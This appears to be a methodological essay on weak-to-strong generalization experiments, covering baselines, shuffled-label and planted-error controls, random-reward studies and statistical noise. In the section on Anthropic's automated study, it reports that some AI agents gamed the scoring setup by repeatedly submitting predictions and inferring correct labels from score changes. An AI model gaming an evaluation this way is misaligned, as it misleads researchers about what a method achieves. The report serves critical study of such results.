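This average applies the formula for the blended training target to test items. A student that learned the blend perfectly and generalized perfectly to new items would give the same answers as the average and get the same score.

A student trained on weak labels has to depart from them to beat its supervisor. Likewise, a student trained on the blend has to depart from it usefully to beat the average, for example by failing to learn supervisor errors that conflict with the labels on similar items. If it can't beat the average, training on the blend has added no accuracy beyond what the two sources already provided.

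In the earlier example with 1,000 items, the supervisor is right on 700 and the prompted model on 760. They agree on 660 items, and the average gives their shared answer on all of them, which is right 560 times. On the other 340, an average with equal weights sides with the more confident model. If that model is right on 65% of them, the average gains another 221 right answers:

| | Right answers | PGR |
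|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 700 | 0 |
| Prompted model | 760 | 0.40 |
| Self-trusting student | 775 | 0.50 |
| Average of supervisor and prompted model | 781 | 0.54 |

The student beats both of its sources, but simple arithmetic on the two models' probabilities does slightly better. The student's gain is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that it learned something from combining them.

The student may still be useful because it doesn't need the supervisor at test time, which matters if the supervisor is a person who can't answer every new question. It may also get some items right that both sources got wrong, which the average can't do on yes-or-no items. If 20 of a student's 775 right answers are on such items, it has learned something the average lacks, but it also misses more than 20 items that the average gets right.

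With a hardened target, where the researcher rounds a fixed prior to 0 or 1, the average always gives the prior's answer if α is above 0.5. This baseline is then identical to the prompted model, so it makes more sense to average the unrounded probabilities. The researcher should also fix α in advance, because choosing the best value with the test answers would give the average an unfair advantage.

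Adding this baseline takes little extra work. Burns and colleagues already saved their supervisors' predictions on the test items to measure agreement, so they would have needed to collect only the prompted model's probabilities.

### Prompting in the 2023 experiments

For the largest models, prompting with five correctly labeled examples rivaled fine-tuning on many tasks. Burns and colleagues also tried prompts with five examples labeled by the supervisor. Small students did poorly with these prompts, but the largest did about as well as students fine-tuned on all the weak labels, or better. Five labels, some of them wrong, can convey little more than the format and roughly what the task is, so plain fine-tuning on weak labels may have added little else for the largest models. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than the five-example prompt. This is some evidence that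 the loss did more than convey the task, although training the student on its own predictions might have had the same effect.

Some of the zero-shot prompts were also vague. The prompt for one ethics dataset described the input only as a statement, to be labeled 1 if it was "correct or just". The model could score low on that dataset because the prompt didn't specify which standard to apply.

In chess, the team gave the model the moves leading up to a puzzle, in the same notation as the games in its pretraining data. Those games came from fairly strong players, but they recorded the moves people actually played, so predicting the next move was a slightly different task from finding the best one, which the puzzles required. Even so, the prompted model beat some students that had much weaker supervisors. Training can therefore leave a student worse than the prompted model, and a PGR near zero,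 as with the smallest supervisors, doesn't show this.

Correct labels don't guarantee an improvement over the prior either. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers to easy puzzles only, with difficulty rated by how human solvers had done. The models beat their zero-shot scores on the full test set, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did about the same as zero-shot or slightly worse. An overall lead over the prompted model can therefore come entirely from easy items, even though weak-to-strong training is meant for hard ones.

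### Training without a supervisor

A model trained on its own predictions can improve considerably. Liu, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with neither a supervisor nor correct labels. For classification tasks, the method works as follows:

1. Put a few examples with random labels in the prompt.
2. Have the model label the training set.
3. Keep the examples it is most confident about, with equal numbers for each possible label.
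4. Use those examples and their new labels in the next prompt, and repeat.

For math problems, the model starts with worked solutions whose steps are out of order. It then solves each problem several times, and its confidence is the share of attempts that reach the most common answer.

The table shows average macro-F1 scores on 17 classification tasks with eight examples in the prompt. Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight.

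| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 40.7 | 36.1 |
| Examples with random labels | 50.3 | 51.0 |
| Examples with correct labels | 56.6 | 57.5 |
| Examples the model labeled and selected | 63.2 | 62.4 |

The model's own labels worked better than correct ones here, probably because the examples in the prompt were chosen differently. The method selects examples the model is confident about, while the researchers drew the correctly labeled examples at random. With 16 examples, the difference in performance almost disappeared.

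Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on labels it had produced. Zero-shot accuracy on grade-school math problems was 44.3%. It fell to 30.2% after one round of fine-tuning, then rose to 49.7% and 51.1% before falling to 50.3%. Prompting with correct worked solutions reached 55.9%.

At its best, the model gained nearly seven points without a supervisor, so a weak-to-strong student with the same lead over its prompted version might owe none of that lead to the weak labels. The model must also have solved at least 12% of the problems that it got wrong when prompted. Self-training might therefore produce some right answers where both the supervisor and the prior were wrong, which could be mistaken for error correction. Scoring the self-trained model on those items would show whether it does.

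The method depends on sensible initial solutions. When they had nothing to do with the problems, accuracy stayed around 3% through all four rounds.

Internal Coherence Maximization, the algorithm from the unsupervised elicitation paper by Wen and colleagues, searches for good labels more systematically. It gives each complete set of labels a score:

score = a × predictability − contradictions

Predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the pretrained model gives each example's label when shown the other labeled examples. The weight a sets how much predictability counts relative to the number of contradictions. Predictability alone would favor giving every example the same label, which the penalty for contradictions rules out.

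The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it escape a set of labels that is consistent but wrong.

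The search often got stuck on a poor set of labels when it started with the model's zero-shot answers to every example. Starting with eight random labels worked better. Self-trusting students may have the same problem, since they may start from similar zero-shot answers and reinforce them.

On a test of common misconceptions, Llama 3 8B did moderately worse when fine-tuned on the algorithm's labels than on correct labels, but the 70-billion-parameter version did about as well with either. When the algorithm's labels work as well as correct ones, a weak-to-strong experiment on the same task can't show that the supervisor was needed. In the poem task, by contrast, the algorithm could not discover the researchers' preference for poems about the sun, so a student that did well would have had to learn it from the supervisor's labels. Tasks like this are a better test of whether a student learns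 from its supervisor.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory of why a model's own labels can be so effective. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviors, meaning how probable they are together. More coherent behavior has a shorter description under the pretrained model, and favoring short descriptions helps prevent overfitting. On this account, methods that seem to need no supervision still rely on the pretraining data. A single prompt uses only part of what the model learned from that data, so a prompted score can understate what the model could do without a supervisor.

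### Anthropic's automated study

The 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, in which AI agents searched for better training methods, included more of these baselines than most. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The models had three kinds of yes-or-no question to answer:

- **Chat:** whether one response is better than another.
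- **Math:** whether a solution is correct.
- **Code:** whether a program is correct.

Each dataset had a second test set that differed from the training data. The math test set used problems from a recent competition, and the code test set used harder problems.

The researchers tuned four existing methods by hand: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation based on zero-shot predictions, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. They also ran a zero-shot baseline with a prompt that Anthropic had already optimized for its own pretrained models. They didn't list an average of the supervisor and the prompted model among their baselines.

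The best of the four tuned methods produced the human PGR of 0.23 on chat. The nine Claude agents that reached 0.97 took 800 combined hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent started with a different research direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human PGR.

The researchers chart the zero-shot PGR for each dataset but don't report the values. They say most baselines scored around 0.2 and that zero-shot predictions were much weaker on code than on math. Edge's *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study's code repository, gives no zero-shot scores either, but it mentions a file of saved baseline results. If that file contains the answers to individual items, other researchers could use it to build the missing four-way split.

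The 0.97 probably overstates what the method would achieve on new data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they chose methods partly by their test scores. Some trained many copies of a model and kept the one that scored best. Others changed one answer at a time and used the change in PGR to work out the correct label. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup, but repeated scoring can favor methods that score well by chance, even when no agent cheats.

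The agents' methods also differed in how much they used the supervisor. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, looked for a direction in the student's internal activations that separated better responses from worse ones, without using labels. The weak labels then determined which end of that direction meant "better" and helped decide which examples to train on. The method trained the student briefly on weak labels, then adjusted it without labels to make its answers confident and consistent when the two responses swapped places. The PGR doesn't measure how much of the result depended on the supervisor.

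Another method used only the weak labels as targets. It trained the student first on the half of the data where the supervisor was most confident, then on all the data with smaller updates. This reached 0.68 on chat, about three times the best hand-tuned result. A self-trusting student may therefore beat an α = 0 baseline because the baseline was poorly tuned.

### Labels that fall back on the prior

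The method closest to a blended target had a PGR of 0.78. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each item and updates the prior accordingly, instead of using a fixed weight.

The prior averages the strong model's prompted answers across several templates and both orders of the two responses. The method then estimates two rates for the supervisor:

- T is the probability that the supervisor answers "yes" when the correct answer is "yes".
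- F is the probability that the supervisor answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

Both rates vary by item. They depend on the supervisor's confidence, the average strength of the prompted preference, how much that preference varies across prompts, and whether the two models agree. If the supervisor says "yes", Bayes' rule gives

new odds of "yes" = prior odds of "yes" × T / F

Suppose the prior gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, so the odds are 0.43. The new probability depends on how well the supervisor separates the two kinds of item:

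| T | F | Probability of "yes" after the supervisor says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the supervisor's label is "yes" equally often whatever the correct answer is. The label therefore carries no information about the correct answer, so the training label depends only on the prior.

The student trains on these new labels. The method then uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability and update the labels, and it does this twice.

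This is a sensible way to combine two sources when the prior is good. But the method has no correct labels, so its estimate of the supervisor's reliability depends partly on the prior. In a simplified case, one pair of rates applies to a whole group of items, the prior gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 on each, and the supervisor labels 70% of them "yes". If the prior is right, nearly all the correct answers are "no", so F must be near 0.7 to explain that many "yes" labels. Even with T at its maximum of 1, a "yes" from the supervisor would then raise the probability only to about 0.07. If the supervisor was in fact right about these items, the method has wrongly attributed a confident error in the prior to an unreliable supervisor.

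A high PGR from this method could therefore mean that it identified the supervisor's errors, or that the prior was good and the method mostly followed it. Two baselines would help distinguish these cases. One is the prompted model with the same templates and orders. The other applies the initial estimates of T and F directly to the supervisor's test answers, without training a student, and would be this method's equivalent of the simple average.

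### Results on math, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues took two methods the agents had developed on chat and applied them to math and code. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The other, which relied heavily on zero-shot predictions, did well on math but made results worse on code, where those predictions were poor.

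We would expect this pattern if the second method owed much of its success to the prior. It isn't proof, because the two datasets differ in other ways, and a method that uses the prior to find label errors would also fail when the prior is poor. With a zero-shot score for each dataset, we can check whether PGR rises and falls with the prompted model's score across many tasks. If it does, the method probably depends on the prior.

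The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used preferences about how helpful chat responses were. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement says the trial tested the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies the method tested as the one with the PGR of 0.78.

Sonnet 4's weak prompted preferences mattered because a prior near 0.5 has odds near 1, which makes the new odds in the formula above close to T / F. As long as T is larger than F, the training label then agrees with the supervisor's on every item. The method can make the student less sure of a weak label but can't reverse it, so it is close to ordinary training on weak labels.

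The researchers asked Sonnet 4 only for a one-word choice between A and B. They suspect that letting the model reason before choosing, or scoring the responses another way, would have produced a stronger signal. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how the method would do with a better prior.

### Letting the student choose its own labels

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student trains on its own answer to a question from a new task only if the estimated probability that the answer is correct is above 0.8. The researchers taught Qwen-14B, the strong model, to estimate this probability by prompting it with science exam questions from the ARC dataset and checking its answers against the answer key.

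The method also smooths the weak labels. Each smoothed label is 90% the original label and 10% an average of the labels in the same batch, with more weight on similar questions. Some of the labels in that average may come from the student itself.

The paper reports PGR on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA):

| Supervisor and training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
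|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, weak labels only | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2, confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2, selective method | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, weak labels only | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-1.8B, confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-1.8B, selective method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The −0.11 on BoolQ, which the paper gives as −10.76%, means that the student trained with the confidence loss did worse than GPT-2, answering 62.2% of questions correctly against GPT-2's 64.9%. The student trained on weak labels alone got 65.9%. Either the student's prior was poor, or training with the confidence loss failed to make use of a good one. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers based their experiments on the code that Burns and colleagues released, in which a student has no answers until it has trained on some weak labels. Because GPT-2's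 labels were so poor, the loss may have reinforced mistakes the student had just learned.

The selective method does better on all three tasks, but unlike the other students, it uses ARC's correct answers. In one of the paper's comparisons, with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, the researchers trained the student to estimate its own knowledge on ARC but gave it only weak labels for the main task. PGR on SciQ rose from 0.45 with plain training to 0.64, even though the student chose none of its own labels. Both datasets contain science questions, so some of what the student learned from ARC's correct answers may have carried over to SciQ. A useful extra baseline would be the same model trained only on correct ARC answers and tested on SciQ.

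In another comparison, the researchers removed the knowledge estimate and smoothed the weak labels using only other weak labels. This reached 0.63 on SciQ, so the student's own answers played at most a small role there. On CosmosQA, it reached only 0.21, the same as plain training, while the full method reached 0.45. Self-generated labels seem to have mattered more on that task, although the extra training on ARC probably accounts for part of the difference.

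The method also depends on how well the student can estimate which questions it will answer correctly. The researchers scored these estimates on a scale where 100% means the questions the model gets right always rank above those it gets wrong, and 50% means the ranking is random. The estimator trained on ARC scored 89% on SciQ and about 80% on the two reading tasks. On grade-school math, it scored 48%, so its estimates were no use for deciding which answers to trust. Supervisors are most likely to need help on harder tasks like this.

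Neither of the paper's main results tables has a row for the prompted model. An appendix charts Qwen-14B's accuracy with a few solved examples in the prompt on several datasets, including SciQ and CosmosQA, but the paper doesn't compare those scores with the students'. On BoolQ, the best student trained with GPT-2's labels answered 68.6% of questions correctly, while the ceiling was 89.9%. If Qwen-14B could answer 69% of those questions correctly from a prompt alone, it would have beaten every student trained with GPT-2's labels.

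## Retraining experiments that trace where right answers come from

The four-way split can show that a student is right on 90 of the 200 items that only its prior got right, but not how many of those answers the student learned from the weak labels. To find out, a researcher has to change the weak labels or the prior, retrain the student and see which answers change.

| What changes | Result if the student corrects errors | Result if it copies its prior | Run on self-trusting students? |
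|---|---|---|---|
| The weight α | It gets some items right that both sources got wrong | It gains where only the prior was right and loses where only the supervisor was | In part: α = 0 against one other setting |
| The prompt behind the prior | Its answers stay the same | Its answers follow the new prior | No published case |
| The prior's answers on some training items | Similar new items stay right | Similar new items turn wrong | No published case |
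| The weak labels | Its right answers disappear when the labels carry no information | Its right answers remain | In part: synthetic errors, but no full shuffle |

"No published case" means that no such experiment appears in the weak-to-strong literature so far, and an unpublished one may exist.

Everything else has to stay fixed between runs, including the number of training items. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies students that learn by linear regression from a supervisor's predictions. A student with too few weak labels lacks enough signal to learn the task, while one with too many can inherit the supervisor's noise. Deleting items instead of altering their labels might therefore change how much of the supervisor's error the student inherits, for reasons unrelated to the student's prior.

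### Varying the weight on the student's own predictions

In this experiment, the researcher computes the prior once, trains a new student for each of several α values from 0 to 1, and plots accuracy in each of the four groups.

Suppose that at α = 0 the student gets 100 of the 140 "only supervisor right" items and 90 of the 200 "only prior right" items, and at α = 0.5 it gets 60 and 150. Its total rises by 20, but it may only have shifted from copying the supervisor toward copying its prior. If its score on the 100 "both wrong" items also rises from 10 to 25, then falls back as α approaches 1, the student has probably learned something from the combination. If that score instead kept rising up to α = 1, the gain would not require the supervisor, because a model trained only on its own predictions can also improve.

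Li and Cai show that for a linear student trained with squared error, training on a mixture of labels gives the same predictions as training one student on each source and mixing their predictions. This provides a null prediction for the experiment. The researcher can average the probabilities of the students trained at α = 0 and α = 1, weighted by α, and compare the result with the student trained at each α in between. If the two students give "yes" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the null prediction at α = 0.5 is 0.45. If both students get a yes-or-no item wrong, the null prediction is wrong at every α.

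Fine-tuning a language model isn't linear, so the real student won't match the prediction exactly. But if it does no better than the mixture in any group, we have little reason to think that training on the blend taught it anything that training on each source separately didn't. The mixture is a stricter baseline than the untrained average of the supervisor and the prior, because both students in the mixture had a chance to filter their labels.

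Published experiments cover only a few points on this curve. Burns and colleagues compared α = 0 with a final value of 0.5 or 0.75, and EleutherAI compared 0 with 0.5. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* comes close to testing both ends of the curve, because it trained students on a weak model's solutions, on solutions the strong model wrote after seeing examples in its prompt, and on both sets together. But it kept only the questions on which the two models reached the same final answer, so the students never trained on conflicts between the two sources, where α matters most.

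### Giving the student a different prior

Two sensible prompts can be about equally accurate but produce different answers on some items. A researcher can compute a prior from each prompt and train one student with each prior, using the same weak labels and α. The informative test items are those where the two priors disagree.

Suppose there are 200 such items. If the first student gives the first prompt's answer on 150 of them and the second student does so on 50, switching the prior changed half of the answers. If the counts are 150 and 140, the prior's targets made little difference, and the students must have gotten most of these answers from something they shared. The prompts need similar accuracy because otherwise the second student might do worse from training on less accurate targets.

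The students share both their weak labels and their starting weights, so an answer that stays the same when the prompt changes could come from the labels or from a preference the model has under any prompt. The experiment is therefore better at detecting copying than at proving correction.

### Planting errors in the prior

A researcher can get around the lack of a convenient second prompt by adding known errors to the prior:

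1. Choose a feature that has nothing to do with the right answer, such as whether a question contains a number.
2. On every training item with that feature, replace the prior p with 1 − p. Leave the weak labels alone.
3. Train one student on the altered targets and a control student on the original ones.
4. Test both students on new items with the feature.

The weight α has to be large enough for the planted errors to change the answers in the targets. Suppose the right answer is "yes", the supervisor's label is 0.7 and the prior is 0.8. Reversing the prior to 0.2 lowers the target from 0.75 to 0.45 at α = 0.5, which changes the answer to "no". At α = 0.25, the target is still 0.575, so the student would still train on the right answer.

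Suppose the test set has 200 new questions that contain a number, and the supervisor is right on 140 of them. The table shows two possible results for the student trained on the altered prior.

| Right answers | Supervisor right (140 items) | Supervisor wrong (60 items) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control student | 124 | 36 | 160 |
| Altered prior, mostly copied | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Altered prior, mostly resisted | 120 | 30 | 150 |

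If a student adopted the planted pattern completely, it would reverse all the control student's answers and get 40 right. The share of the planted error that a student inherits is therefore

inherited share = (160 − right answers) / (160 − 40)

This is 90/120 = 75% for the student that mostly copied and 10/120 = 8% for the one that mostly resisted.

The column for the supervisor's errors is the most useful for attributing a gain. The control student answers 36 of these items correctly. In the copying case, at least 30 of those answers disappear when the prior changes, so they depended on the prior. In the other case, the net loss is six. The remaining 30 did not need the prior's targets, but the student still started from a model that may have known the answers.

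To remove that possibility, the researcher can plant the error in the model itself. The researcher fine-tunes the strong model on wrong answers to questions with numbers, checks that its prompted answers to new questions of this kind are now wrong, and only then starts weak-to-strong training. The confidence loss requires this version anyway, because it has no fixed prior to edit. But a mistake from brief fine-tuning may be easier to undo than one from pretraining, so a student that recovers from a planted error might still keep errors it learned in pretraining.

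It would also help to reverse the same number of priors on randomly chosen items. No feature of a new question would then predict whether its answer should be reversed, so any loss of accuracy in this version reflects general damage from noisy targets. The extra loss in the systematic version comes from the student learning the reversals as a pattern.

### Shuffling the weak labels

For a self-trusting student, shuffling the weak labels among all the training items is close to an instruction to keep its prior. In a balanced dataset, the average shuffled label is 0.5, so the average target is

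(1 − α) × 0.5 + αp

This value is on the same side of 0.5 as p for any α above 0. With p = 0.3, it is 0.40 at α = 0.5 and 0.48 at α = 0.1. If a student trained this way is right on as many of the supervisor's errors as the original student, the content of the weak labels was not needed for that score. Comparing the two students item by item would show whether they are right on the same errors.

A milder version preserves the supervisor's accuracy by shuffling the weak labels separately among items whose correct answer is "yes" and items whose correct answer is "no". If the supervisor labeled 350 of 500 "yes" items correctly, 350 labels are still right after the shuffle, but the 150 errors now fall on random "yes" items. A student that learns from its labels should find these errors easier to correct, because they conflict with the labels on similar items, while a student that copies its prior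 should hardly change.

### Supervisors with the same accuracy and different errors

Burns and colleagues ran experiments of this second kind. Their linear classifiers filtered out random errors but largely kept errors they could reproduce.

Even when the supervisors' errors were reproducible, the students didn't agree with them on every test item, probably because the students had limited data and light regularization (a penalty on large weights). Random errors have no pattern for a student to reproduce on new items. If the labels are 70% accurate and the student is right on 90% of items, the student and the labels agree on only 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%.

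These classifiers didn't use their own predictions as targets, but the team also fine-tuned language models on synthetic errors, with and without the confidence loss. Starting from correct labels, they flipped enough to match a weak model's accuracy. They chose the flipped items in several ways:

- at random
- by taking the longest or the shortest questions
- by taking the items on which the ceiling model was least confident
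- by taking the items on which it was most confidently right

PGR varied widely between these sets of labels, even though all were equally accurate. Students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. The confidence loss sometimes helped even when the errors were easy to imitate.

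The team then made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding a sentence with its answer to every prompt. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 for plain students and from around 0.8 to 0.046 for students trained with the confidence loss. This is the most direct published evidence that self-trusting students don't always keep their priors, possibly because α starts at 0. The students could learn to repeat the added sentence before their own predictions had much weight, and the loss would then reinforce that habit. The sentence may also have changed the students' answers before any training. Repeating the experiment with a fixed prior, computed from the original prompts, would separate these explanations.

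### The same design for errors in the prior

Nobody appears to have varied which items the prior gets wrong while keeping its accuracy fixed. A researcher could hold accuracy at, say, 76% and compare the prior's real errors with errors on random items, on the longest questions, or on the items the supervisor also gets wrong. If the student does much better with random errors than with the prior's real ones, it has been learning a pattern in the real ones. Errors that overlap with the supervisor's should be the hardest to correct, because both parts of the target are wrong.

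Li and Cai's theory suggests that a prior's errors will usually be harder to filter than a supervisor's. A supervisor may make some errors that the student can't represent and so doesn't inherit, but a strong model's prior comes from the student's own network. If the student can represent its prior exactly, training on the blend gives

student = (1 − α) × (student trained on weak labels) + α × prior

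The filter acts on the weak labels but not on the prior, so the prior's errors enter the student's predictions scaled only by α. Fine-tuned language models may not behave this way. Planting the same kind of error in the weak labels and in the prior would test whether they do.

### Random labels in prompts

Controls with uninformative signals matter because such signals can raise scores considerably. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave 12 language models prompts with 16 solved examples, then replaced the examples' labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, this lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, which kept most of their improvement over prompts without examples. In some settings, examples with only wrong labels preserved more than 90% of the improvement.

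The examples helped in other ways. Replacing their text with unrelated sentences lowered several models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the possible labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) showed that these averages hide large differences between tasks. It measured how sensitive performance was to the correctness of the labels, with 0 meaning no effect. Sensitivity ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.815, with the highest value on a hate speech dataset. A control on one task therefore can't replace a control on another. These experiments also left the models' weights unchanged, so they don't show how much a student could gain from training on random labels.

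### Random rewards in training

The best-known evidence that training can help even when its signal carries no information about which answers are right comes from reinforcement learning on math problems. A model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the check with a coin toss. With these random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, from a starting score of 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, and rewarding only selected wrong answers added 24.1.

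Much of the gain seems to have come from the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65% of its solutions included code, which it could not run. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Without any training, making the model begin each solution with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points.

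Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the probability of a solution. They show that clipping favors solutions to which the model already assigns high probability. Runs without clipping did not reliably improve. If this explanation is right, the random rewards strengthened the model's prior, much as shuffled labels would strengthen a self-trusting student's prior.

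The gains didn't carry over well to other models or newer problems. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. On problems from a 2025 competition, written after the models' training data ended, training Qwen with rewards other than correct ones changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but found that much of it only restored the score the model had without its official chat template, the standard formatting around a question. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a trained model should at least beat the same model with a good prompt.

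*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause as an open question, with clipping, memorized test problems and the strength of the starting model as rival explanations. Memorization is a serious possibility because Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% of a problem's text, could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites a replication in which random rewards brought no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

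*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), one of the follow-up studies, looked at individual questions, as a weak-to-strong control should. On LiveMathBench, where it found no sign of memorization, accuracy rose only slightly, and the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. This suggests that the model was learning the expected format. Similarly, if a student corrects the same supervisor errors when trained on real labels and on shuffled ones, the natural conclusion is that the answers didn't come from the supervisor.

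*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic questions to avoid memorized problems. The researchers also held the training signal fixed and changed the starting model, which weak-to-strong researchers have not yet done with a planted prior. They took two snapshots of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from soon after it began training on more selective data. They trained both on the same written solutions with the same random rewards, with 16 runs for each combination.

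| Source of the solutions | Snapshot trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier snapshot | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later snapshot | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later snapshot | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later snapshot gained more from identical signals, so the difference must come from what it had learned before. The instruction in the prompt also mattered. When the team replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, a somewhat later snapshot rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%.

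None of these reinforcement learning experiments involved a weak supervisor or a blended target, so their numbers don't predict how shuffled labels would affect a self-trusting student. They do affect how to design a shuffled-label control. The control should start from the same snapshot as the real student, use the same prompt, and be run many times. With the earlier snapshot's solutions, one run of the later snapshot gained 66.5 points from random rewards, while the average gain was 4.5.

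## Errors and limits in the measurement

In the 1,000-item example, Student B got 20 of the 100 both-wrong items right. Sampling error, chance changes and mistakes in the answer key can each distort a count this small.

### Small groups

If the test items are a random sample of the questions the student might face, 20 right out of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. With 80 right out of 400, the interval is 16% to 24%. But if only a tenth of all items fall in the group, a researcher needs a test of about 4,000 items to get 400 in the group.

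Two students usually take the same test, so a paired test is the right way to compare them. McNemar's test ignores the items that both students get right or both get wrong. It asks whether the remaining items favor one student more than coin tosses would. Suppose one student gets 20 of the 100 items right and another gets 12:

| Both students right | Only the first right | Only the second right | p-value |
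|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 14 | 6 | 0.12 |

Both rows have totals of 20 and 12, but the first row gives much stronger evidence that the first student is better. The published totals alone would not show this, which is another reason to save every answer.

It makes sense to run McNemar's test separately in each group. Across all 1,000 items, Students A and B differ on 240, and each is right on 120 of those, so the test finds no difference between them. But four separate tests give four chances of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, which gives 0.0125, and then even the p-value of 0.02 is not significant.

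### Answers that change with the random seed

McNemar's test compares two trained students. It can't show whether the same difference would appear if someone trained both again with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

Retraining can change many answers while leaving accuracy almost the same. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, 2021) fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two copies that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different answers on about 8% of items, but their accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other.

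The rate depends heavily on the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned another model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds per task. The last column of this table is calculated from their averages:

| Task | Accuracy | Answers that differ between two runs | Errors in one run that another run gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
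| Sentiment of movie reviews (SST-2) | 96% | 2% | about 25% |
| Yes-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 85% | 5% | 17% |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 68% | 21% | 33% |
| Choosing the likelier cause or effect (COPA) | 73% | 32% | 60% |

Even on the easiest task, where only 2% of answers changed, a new seed fixed about a quarter of the errors, so the overall rate of change badly understates the noise among items a model gets wrong. Chance would explain 2 of Student B's 20 right answers if it flipped 2% of the both-wrong items, but it could explain all 20 if it flipped a quarter of them. Items that two models missed are probably harder than one model's errors, and their wrong answers may be more stable, so a researcher has to measure the rate on the both-wrong items themselves.

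Repeated seeds make this possible. The researcher trains ten students on the real weak labels and ten on shuffled ones, then lists the both-wrong items that the first set gets right in at least five more runs than the second. Some items will make the list by luck. A method from Zhong and colleagues estimates how many:

1. Split the 20 students into two mixed groups, each with five students trained on real labels and five trained on shuffled labels.
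2. Count the items on which the first mixed group beats the second by the same margin. The groups don't differ systematically, so these items pass only by chance.
3. Subtract this count from the number of items on the original list.

If 18 items pass in the real comparison and 4 in the mixed one, the labels' content helped on an estimated 14 items or more. Zhong and colleagues proved that the expected difference is a lower bound on the true share if the runs are independent. The researcher should choose the margin in advance, because picking the one with the largest difference slightly inflates the result.

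By this method, a large BERT model did much worse than a small one on 4.2% of items, compared with 0.3% in the mixed comparison, so it was really worse on at least 3.9%. Its overall accuracy was 10 points higher.

Students in a weak-to-strong experiment usually share one pretrained model and one set of weak labels, so the estimate applies only to that pair of models. Applying the same procedure to the split by Goel and colleagues would require several extra copies of the strong model instead of one.

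### Mistakes in the answer key

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 30 of the 100 items where it marks both the supervisor and the prompted model wrong. If these are yes-no items, both were actually right on those 30. A student that appears to correct them there has made a new mistake, and a student that the key marks wrong is right.

If all 20 of Student B's apparent corrections are on the 70 items with a correct key, it corrected 29% of the real errors its sources shared, and 30 of its 80 apparent failures were right answers. If all 20 are on the other 30 items, it corrected no errors and made 20 new ones, and 10 of its 80 apparent failures were right answers.

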